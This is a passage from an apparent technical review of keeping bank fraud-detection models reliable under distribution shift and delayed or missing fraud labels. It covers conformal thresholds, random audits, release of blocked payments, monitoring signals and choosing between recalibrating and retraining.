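If every scam scored below the threshold, the share would be 37%. More generally, when a fraction *ε* of frauds are of a new type and the rest are unchanged, the limit can rise from α to as much as (1 − *ε*)α + *ε*. Chen and colleagues cite a general bound of this kind, in which the loss of coverage depends on the distance between the calibration data and the new data. The bank can't calculate such a bound in advance because it doesn't know *ε*.

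Recalibrating on recent frauds restores the limit on missed frauds but sends more payments to review. If a quarter of the new scams score below 0.001, the bank would have to lower its approval threshold from 0.01 to about 0.001 to keep missed frauds near 10%. About 10% of legitimate payments score above that level, so analysts would receive roughly 100,000 of every million payments, up from about 30,000. Chen and colleagues add that distribution shift makes a threshold based on few frauds even less stable, because the model then confidently scores more frauds as legitimate.

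Exchangeability can fail even without change over time. Lawal and colleagues calibrated conformal methods for aircraft engines on either whole held-out engines or random held-out records from engines in the training data. Using random records lowered coverage on new engines by two to six percentage points, because the model predicted the familiar engines more accurately. The equivalent mistake for payments is to train on some of a card's payments and calibrate on the others. A bank should put all of a card's payments, and preferably all of a fraud campaign's, in either the training set or the calibration set.

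### Weighted thresholds, which need no new labels

Weighted conformal prediction addresses changes in the mix of payments. It gives a larger weight to calibration cases that resemble the new payments:

*w*(*x*) = how common features *x* are now / how common they were in the calibration data

To estimate the weights, an engineer takes equal numbers of old and new payments and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a payment an 80% chance of being new, its weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The engineer then sorts the calibration cases by nonconformity score and adds up their weights until they reach 1 − α of the total weight, which includes the weight of the payment being judged. The score at that point is the threshold. The method uses the old labels and the features of new payments, so the bank doesn't have to wait for disputes.

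Unequal weights reduce the amount of evidence. The effective sample size is

(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

If 20 of 100 calibration frauds have a weight of 4 and the other 80 have a weight of 0.25, the effective sample size is about 31. A very unusual payment can also have so much weight that no finite threshold is high enough. In this example, with a 10% limit, that happens to any payment with a weight above about 11. The prediction set then contains both labels, and the payment goes to an analyst.

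In the engineering benchmark, the weighted method had close to 95% coverage on the cases it answered, with one clear exception, where it answered only 3% of cases and was right on 67% of those. But under hard shift, it declined to answer 85% of cases on average. Under partial shift, it declined at most 1% of cases on the datasets with an effective sample size above 120, and 76% on the dataset where that size was 7. With exact weights instead of estimated ones, it declined slightly more cases (28% against 26%), which suggests that the obstacle was a shortage of relevant calibration cases. Few banks have enough fraud cases to avoid this shortage, because the fraud threshold uses only the fraudulent calibration cases.

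The method also can't adjust to fraud that imitates legitimate behaviour. If scam transfers have familiar features, the classifier doesn't detect them as new, their weights stay near 1, and the threshold doesn't move. The method keeps answering even though its guarantee no longer applies. On the two engineering datasets where the link between inputs and outcome had changed, coverage of the answered cases was still 95% and 97%, but the method didn't ensure this.

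### Adaptive thresholds, which need continuous labels

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, reacts to errors instead of features. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the method keeps adjusting the error rate so that coverage is right in the long run. After each case with a known outcome, it updates the working error rate α*ₜ*:

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + *γ*(α − error*ₜ*)

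Here α is the target, *γ* is a step size, and error*ₜ* is 1 if the prediction set left out the true label and 0 otherwise. Suppose a bank applies this to frauds with a 10% target and a step size of 0.01. Each missed fraud lowers the working rate by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the system more cautious, and each covered fraud raises it by 0.1 points. These changes balance when one fraud in ten is missed, whatever the cause, so the method can respond to new tactics that weighting would overlook.

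This requires outcomes to arrive in order and without much delay, but fraud outcomes don't. Analysts can confirm a fraud that the system caught within hours, while a missed one may stay hidden until the cardholder disputes it weeks later. If 50 caught frauds are confirmed before the first missed one, the working error rate climbs from 10% to 15%, and the system approves more risky payments for no good reason. A bank could avoid this bias by updating only on payments old enough for disputes to have arrived, but the threshold would then respond to older fraud. The guarantee is also an average over a long period, so the error rate can exceed its target for a month as long as later months make up for it.

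### Training a second model to find the first one's failures

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, propose a method that uses a modest number of recent labels. The researchers are from the University of Southern California and the bank Capital One, and they give fraud detection as a clear example of a setting where data keep shifting while new labels are slow and expensive. Their method leaves the old model as it is and proceeds as follows:

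1. The engineer collects labelled cases from the current population and splits them at random into two parts.
2. On the first part, she records whether the old model's decision was right or wrong for each case.
3. She trains an audit model to predict this. Its inputs can include the original features, the old model's confidence, the disagreement within an ensemble and the distance from the old training data.
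4. She combines the audit model's output with the old model's and uses the second part to set a conformal threshold.

Because the calibration cases are recent, the guarantee applies to the current population, whatever kind of shift produced it. The audit model is meant to direct caution to the cases where the old model now fails. It also tests whether ensemble disagreement is useful, since it will rely on disagreement only to the extent that disagreement predicts recent errors.

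With two classes, step 4 is simple. If the audit model gives the old model's decision a 70% chance of being right, the fraud probability is 70% when the old model labels the payment fraudulent and 30% when it labels it legitimate. The audit model therefore amounts to a new, smaller fraud model that can use the old one's output. Training it should take fewer labels than retraining a large network if the old model is still mostly right. The error predictor from Mastercard works on the same principle but has no conformal step.

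A second version of the method gives separate guarantees to groups of cases, defined by whether the audit model's output is above or below levels such as 0.5 or 0.7. Those guarantees are only as useful as the audit model. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for the cases on which the old model is truly unreliable, coverage is at least

1 − α − (1 + α) × (share of all cases put in the wrong group) / (share of cases in the unreliable group)

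If 10% of cases are truly unreliable and the audit model puts 2% of all cases in the wrong group, a 90% coverage target guarantees only 68% coverage for the unreliable cases.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with five classes, on microscope images of possible tumours and on CIFAR-10. In the main tests, about 10% of the new cases came from a shifted source, such as a different hospital. They used 200 to 5,000 recent labels for the artificial data and up to 2,000 for the images. Every method reached 90% coverage overall, but ordinary conformal prediction fell well short on cases that were hard for the old model, even after temperature scaling. Retraining the old model covered more of the hard cases but made the prediction sets unnecessarily large, especially with few labels. The audited versions covered more of the hard cases while keeping the sets small.

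None of these tests had a class as rare as fraud, and rarity would cause two problems. First, at a 0.2% fraud rate, 5,000 randomly chosen payments contain about ten frauds. An even split would leave five for training the audit model and five for calibration, but a 10% limit on missed frauds needs at least nine for calibration alone. Second, the basic guarantee covers all cases together, so a bank would again have to set a separate threshold for frauds and collect many more of them. Labelling mostly suspicious payments would supply frauds faster, but these would be frauds the old model already flags, so they would not be exchangeable with the ones it misses.

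The researchers say the method's main limitation when labels are scarce is the quality of the audit model. As a fallback, they suggest using a further set of recent cases to compare the audited method with retraining, and keeping the audited method only if it covers significantly more of the unreliable cases. This comparison requires labels beyond those used for training and calibration.

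## Checking the flags when true outcomes arrive late or never

Methods that adapt to new fraud need recent cases with known outcomes, but a bank knows the outcomes of only some recent payments. A dispute can arrive months after the payment, a blocked payment never leads to one, and some cardholders never notice the theft. The missing outcomes are not a random sample, so their absence biases any check of calibration or of the flags.

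### How missing outcomes distort a check

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that when neither the model's decision nor the true outcome affects which labels arrive late, the delay merely makes an estimate out of date. Fraud labels do not meet this condition. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) notes that fraudulent payments get their labels quickly, while most genuine ones get theirs only after a fixed waiting period.

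Suppose 2,000 of a bank's million payments yesterday were fraudulent, and the bank has confirmed 600 of the frauds so far. If it counts all other payments as genuine, it estimates a fraud rate of 0.06% instead of 0.2%. If it counts only payments with confirmed labels, nearly all of them are frauds. The usual solution is to wait. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes a 60-day gap at the payments company Stripe between the newest payments used to build a model and the day of training. The validation results are therefore already two months old when the model makes its first decision.

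Some true outcomes never arrive, however long the bank waits. Habibpour and colleagues point out that a fraudulent payment counts as genuine if no investigator inspects it and no customer reports it. This can make a poor model look well calibrated. Suppose a model gives 10,000 payments an average fraud probability of 1%, although 2% are fraudulent. The bank flags 500 for review, and analysts find all 80 frauds among them. It approves the other 9,500, and customers report only 20 of the 120 frauds they contain. The bank therefore records 100 frauds, or 1% of payments, which matches the model's average.

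| | True outcomes | Bank's records |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds among 500 flagged payments | 80 | 80 |
| Frauds among 9,500 approved payments | 120 | 20 |
| Overall fraud rate | 2% | 1% |
| Share of frauds the flags caught | 40% | 80% |

The model looks perfectly calibrated, and its flags look twice as good as they are. A model that correctly predicted 2% would seem to overstate the risk, and recalibrating it on these records would wrongly halve its predictions.

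Declining a purchase also hides its outcome. As Leitão and colleagues note, only approved purchases can turn out to be fraudulent. In the card data that Sethi and colleagues used, the issuer had declined about half of all transactions, so disputes could reveal outcomes only for the other half.

Whether blocking also distorts calibration among the remaining payments depends on how the bank chooses what to block. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, derive a formula for payments, or other cases, with similar scores. Let the gap be the outcome (1 or 0) minus the score:

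average gap among remaining cases = average gap among all cases + covariance(gap, remaining) / share remaining

If the bank blocks on the score alone, blocking and fraud are uncorrelated at any given score, and a calibrated score stays calibrated for the payments that remain. If the bank uses other information, the two may be correlated. Suppose 1,000 payments have a correct fraud probability of 5%, and a hand-written rule blocks 25 of the 50 frauds but no legitimate payments. The fraud rate among the remaining payments is 25/975, or 2.6%, so the correct score of 5% looks almost twice as high as it should be.

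Somani and colleagues measured this effect in Microsoft's advertising system, where they had relevance labels even for ads the system had filtered out. Expected calibration error rose from about 0.017 before filtering to 0.080 after it, with no change to the model. Fitting a new calibration map on the ads that remained cut the post-filtering error by 60% to 71%. A bank should likewise calibrate on the payments that reach the decision in question. A map fitted on payments that passed the blocking rules would understate the risk of payments the rules had not yet screened.

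### Releasing some blocked payments at random

A bank can let through a few of the payments it would otherwise block to learn whether they are fraudulent. Manapat gives an example with invented numbers, in which a company's model blocks payments that score above 50 out of 100. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50, and the company releases a random 5% of them. Of the 5,000 released payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment counts as 20, so the model would have blocked an estimated 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50, which gives a recall of 80,000/90,000, or 89%. If the company counted each released payment only once, it would find 4,000 high-scoring frauds out of 14,000 and estimate a recall of 29%.

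Releasing those 4,000 frauds would cost $800,000 at $200 each. Manapat therefore recommends releasing a larger share of payments just above the threshold, where the outcome is less certain, and perhaps only one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the highest scores. Each released payment then gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of release. This makes the estimates noisier, because a single fraud released with a chance of one in 1,000 counts as 1,000 frauds. A card issuer may be able to avoid most of the loss by phoning a random sample of cardholders whose payments it blocked.

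### How many approvals to audit

Approved payments need random audits as well, because customers don't report every fraud. In an audit, an analyst investigates a payment that the bank would otherwise have approved automatically. In the example with 9,500 approvals, auditing 500 at random would find about six frauds, whereas the bank would expect one based on its records.

If a share *r* of approved payments is fraudulent, the chance that *n* random audits find no fraud is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For *r* = 0.5% and *n* = 598, that chance is just under 5%. A bank that audits 598 approvals and finds no fraud can therefore claim a fraud rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence. Claiming a rate below 0.1% requires 2,995 audits with no fraud found, and claiming a rate below 0.02% requires 14,978.

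Finding one fraud raises the number of audits needed for the 0.5% limit to about 950, and finding two raises it to about 1,260. A bank should plan for more than the minimum of 598 audits, because even a safe system with a true rate of 0.2% has only a 30% chance of showing no fraud in a sample of that size.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every fraud they review. The analysts in the 2022 retail experiment missed half. If auditors missed as many, 598 clean audits would support a limit of only 1%. Auditors therefore need a more reliable check than rereading the record, such as calling the cardholder.

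### Why past audits cannot certify today's payments

Even perfect audits cover only past payments, and Deng proves that they cannot guarantee anything about today's payments without an assumption about how quickly fraud can change. The proof compares two possible worlds with identical payments, scores, audits and confirmed outcomes so far. In one, none of the payments that the bank is about to approve automatically is fraudulent, and in the other, all of them are. The bank has the same information in both worlds and makes the same decision, so any guarantee of a fraud rate below 100% is false in the second. That world is implausible, but the bank can rule it out only by assuming some limit on how quickly fraud changes.

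Deng's framework makes this assumption explicit by charging for the age of the evidence. The bank may automate an action for a range of scores only if

upper limit from audits + *L* × average age of audits ≤ risk limit

Here *L* is the most the bank thinks the risk could rise per period. Pooling more periods gives more audits but older ones. If outcomes take three days to arrive and the bank pools 25 days of audits, the audits are on average 3 + 24/2, or 15, days old.

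On the first test day of the IEEE-CIS data, for example, the system had 6,643 audited payments scoring up to 0.0373, with an average age of 15.2 days. Of these payments, 85 (1.28%) were fraudulent. The upper limit was 1.906%, just within the allowed 2%. The remaining 0.094 percentage points would allow for the risk to rise by about 0.006 points a day. If the bank thought the risk could rise by 0.01 points a day, the total would be 2.06%, and it would have to try a lower threshold.

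The upper limit is stricter than in a single test because the system tests many thresholds repeatedly, and each test is another chance to approve an unsafe one by luck. Deng divides the 5% chance of error among all the tests. With 40 thresholds for each of two actions, the number of clean audits required on the first day is 1,572 instead of 598, and it increases slowly after that.

The full procedure has seven steps, which the bank repeats each period:

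1. It picks payments to audit at random, giving each the same known chance.
2. It uses only the audited outcomes that have arrived.
3. For each possible threshold, it takes a window of past audits, chosen without looking at the errors, and finds the number of audits, the number of errors and the average age.
4. It adds the age allowance to the upper limit and accepts the threshold if the total is within the risk limit.
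5. It uses the highest accepted threshold for approvals and the lowest for blocks. If none passes, it turns off that automatic action.
6. If the two ranges overlap, it keeps automatic approval and turns off automatic blocking for the period.
7. It sends all other payments to analysts and counts audits of automated payments towards the same workload.

### What the framework achieved in simulation

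Deng simulated the audits with a program that hid the known labels in each public dataset and revealed a random selection of them after three periods, which meant three days for IEEE-CIS, three hours for ULB and three time steps for Elliptic++. No analyst judged any payment. These are the results with *L* = 0, which assumes that risk has not changed since the audits:

| | IEEE-CIS | ULB | Elliptic++ |
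|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on fraud among approvals | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Share of payments audited | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Decided automatically | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Total reviewed, including audits | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Actual fraud among approvals | 1.38% | 0.013% | 1.93% |

The automated and reviewed shares add up to more than 100% because analysts also audit some automated payments. Fraud among approvals stayed within the limit on average. But no threshold for automatic blocking passed on either card dataset, so analysts had to decide every high-scoring payment. On ULB, the automated share ranged from about 33% to 96% over ten random selections of payments to audit.

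The choice of limit matters as much as the method. About 3.7% of the IEEE-CIS test payments were fraudulent, so a 2% limit was fairly loose. With a limit of 0.1%, the system automated nothing on that dataset.

More auditing can increase automation and reduce the total number of reviews. On IEEE-CIS, raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% reduced total reviews from 27.0% to 23.2%, because the extra evidence allowed more automatic approvals. At a 30% audit rate, the added audits pushed the total up to 37.6%. A large card issuer could audit a far smaller share, because the strength of the evidence depends on the number of audits. With a million payments a day, auditing 0.05% would provide 15,000 audits a month.

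A simpler rule that also used recent audits, but had no age allowance, required 0.9 to 7.2 percentage points less review. Deng attributes this difference to accounting for the age of evidence. But the allowance was zero in this comparison, so the difference must have another cause, such as how each rule calculates its upper limit.

Deng then raised *L* while leaving the payments unchanged, which tests how much automation survives a more cautious assumption. Each column gives the share of cases decided automatically for one assumed rise in risk per period, expressed as a share of the risk limit:

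| Dataset (period) | No rise | 1% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS (day) | 84.4% | 53.0% | 5.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ULB (hour) | 67.4% | 40.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Elliptic++ (time step) | 81.3% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Bank Account Fraud (month) | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Before running the Bank Account Fraud test, Deng specified that automation should fall to zero at 10%, but it barely changed. The audits were only one month old, so the allowance used only a tenth of the risk limit. The test was also easy, because 1.3% of the applications were fraudulent, so approving all of them would have met the 2% limit.

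Choosing *L* remains a matter of judgement. In a separate simulation of unsafe score ranges, Deng found that the system wrongly approved up to 99.96% of them with no allowance, 61% with half the necessary allowance and 4% with the right one. An allowance 50% too large reduced this to 0.05%, but it also cut the average chance of approving a safe range from 29.5% to 1.2%. Past data were little help in choosing *L* because they contained so few audits that the estimated upper limits on past changes were typically 8 to 16 times the risk limit.

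### Choosing reviews for what they teach

Random audits mostly find genuine payments, so a bank may prefer to review cases that would teach its model more, an approach called active learning. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, tested it on 12 million card transactions from the payments company Worldline, covering 60 days. Investigators could check 100 cases a day, and the baseline always chose the 100 riskiest. The alternatives replaced five of these with random transactions, unusual ones or ones with scores near 0.5.

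None of these alternatives beat the baseline at finding fraud among each day's 100 alerts, and the random and unusual choices did significantly worse. The researchers did improve precision, by 5.8%, when they added 1,000 random unreviewed transactions a day to the training data and labelled them all genuine. This probably helped because the reviewed cases alone gave the model a distorted picture of ordinary payments. A few of the added labels would have been wrong, which matters little for ranking but makes such data unsuitable for checking a fraud rate.

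Scores near 0.5 may have been a poor choice for finding uncertain cases because the researchers had balanced the classes for training. In their card-level data, 0.13% of all cards were fraudulent, compared with only 0.35% of cards scoring between 0.49 and 0.51 and 62% of those scoring above 0.99. The most uncertain cases were therefore near the top of the scale. A fairer test of uncertainty-based reviews would first correct the scores for this balancing. The study also judged each strategy by the fraud it caught over two months, which gives little credit for discovering a scheme that becomes common later.

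Later work suggests further reasons for caution. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026), on financial audits, notes that labels from the top of a ranking are mostly for cases the model already scores as suspicious. It found no earlier study of whether training on such labels reveals new types of anomaly or only more of the same. In *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies*, Lie and Chignell (2024) chose cases to label by subtracting the analyst's uncertainty from the model's. This improved the model more than existing selection methods did, but less skilled analysts were overconfident in their labels.

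A bank can train on the labels from both kinds of review, but it should estimate error rates either from the random audits alone or by weighting each case by its known chance of selection.

### What a bank can detect without labels

While a bank waits for outcomes, it can monitor its payments and scores. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested three signals together on IEEE-CIS: shifts in the scores, in the features and in the model's uncertainty. Adding noise to three features changed the combined signal in all five monthly test periods, but relabelling frauds as legitimate without altering the features changed it in none.

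The second result follows from the design, because identical features produce identical scores. The blind spot is still serious, since fraud that closely imitates genuine payments has much the same effect. The perfect detection of noise is less impressive because Solozobov compared each altered month with an unaltered copy of the same month, which no bank has.

Common monitoring thresholds can also miss changes that matter for fraud. Many financial firms use the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each score range:

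index = sum over ranges of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

A population stability index above 0.2 usually counts as a significant shift. But if the share of payments in the alert range doubles from 1% to 2%, the index calculated over two ranges, alert and non-alert, is only 0.007. A fraud team should therefore watch the number of high-scoring payments directly.

Solozobov describes other signals without testing them. Models of different designs may disagree about a new kind of fraud, but not if they all learned from the same misleading data. Complaints and analysts' overrides can reveal errors that the scores do not, but they arrive later and change with staffing. Early disputes can help a bank estimate total fraud. If 30% of frauds normally come to light within a day and the bank confirms 900 on the first day, the total is probably near 3,000. That estimate fails if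 customers start reporting faster or slower.

The error predictor from Sethi and colleagues comes closer to measuring performance. It raises an alert if it estimates that false positives have risen by 25% or that the share of fraud value detected has fallen by 25%. On both datasets it signalled a decline in the fourth month of testing, while other methods did so in the fifth or sixth. On the card transactions, false positives rose by 201% over six months, and the predictor estimated a rise of 170%.

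Its estimates of missed fraud are less convincing. The detected share of fraud value fell by 56% on one dataset and 32% on the other, but the estimated drops were 34% and 51%. The published formula also divides by the total value of fraud, which a bank does not know until the labels arrive. Because the predictor learns from past errors, it may miss the same new scams as the fraud model.

### When to widen review, recalibrate or retrain

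Sending more payments to analysts is quick to start and easy to reverse, so it requires the least evidence. A team should do it when any of these signs appears:

- The upper limit from audits, plus the age allowance, exceeds the risk limit.
- Too few recent audits have arrived to support the current thresholds.
- Audits find several frauds among payments that every network scored as safe.
- Early disputes, complaints or high-scoring payments rise sharply, and no holiday or new product explains it.

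If analysts have no spare time, the team can lower the blocking threshold for the riskiest payments or hold them until someone is free.

Recalibrating and retraining require outcomes, because the choice between them depends on whether the model still ranks payments correctly. Suppose a team audits payments in three score ranges:

| Predicted fraud rate | Audited rate if recalibration is enough | Audited rate if the model needs retraining |
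|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 1% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 1% |

In the middle column, the odds of fraud have tripled everywhere but the ranking of payments is unchanged, so a new calibration map will fix the probabilities. In the last column, the score no longer separates risky payments from safe ones, and no calibration map can fix that. With 2,000 audits in the lowest range, the team would expect to find about 6 frauds in the middle column's scenario and 20 in the last column's. The team should also compare different kinds of payment, because a model can fail completely on one fraud scheme while its overall ranking looks normal. If retraining on recent frauds does not help with that scheme, the bank probably needs to record new information about each payment.

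Retraining only on payments the bank did not block can introduce a new error. According to the abstract of a Stripe talk published by PyData, fraud would then be under-represented in the training data, and new models would lose the ability to detect the kinds of fraud that the old model had stopped. The bank can prevent this by including randomly released payments and weighting each by the inverse of its chance of release, so a payment with a one-in-20 chance gets a weight of 20.
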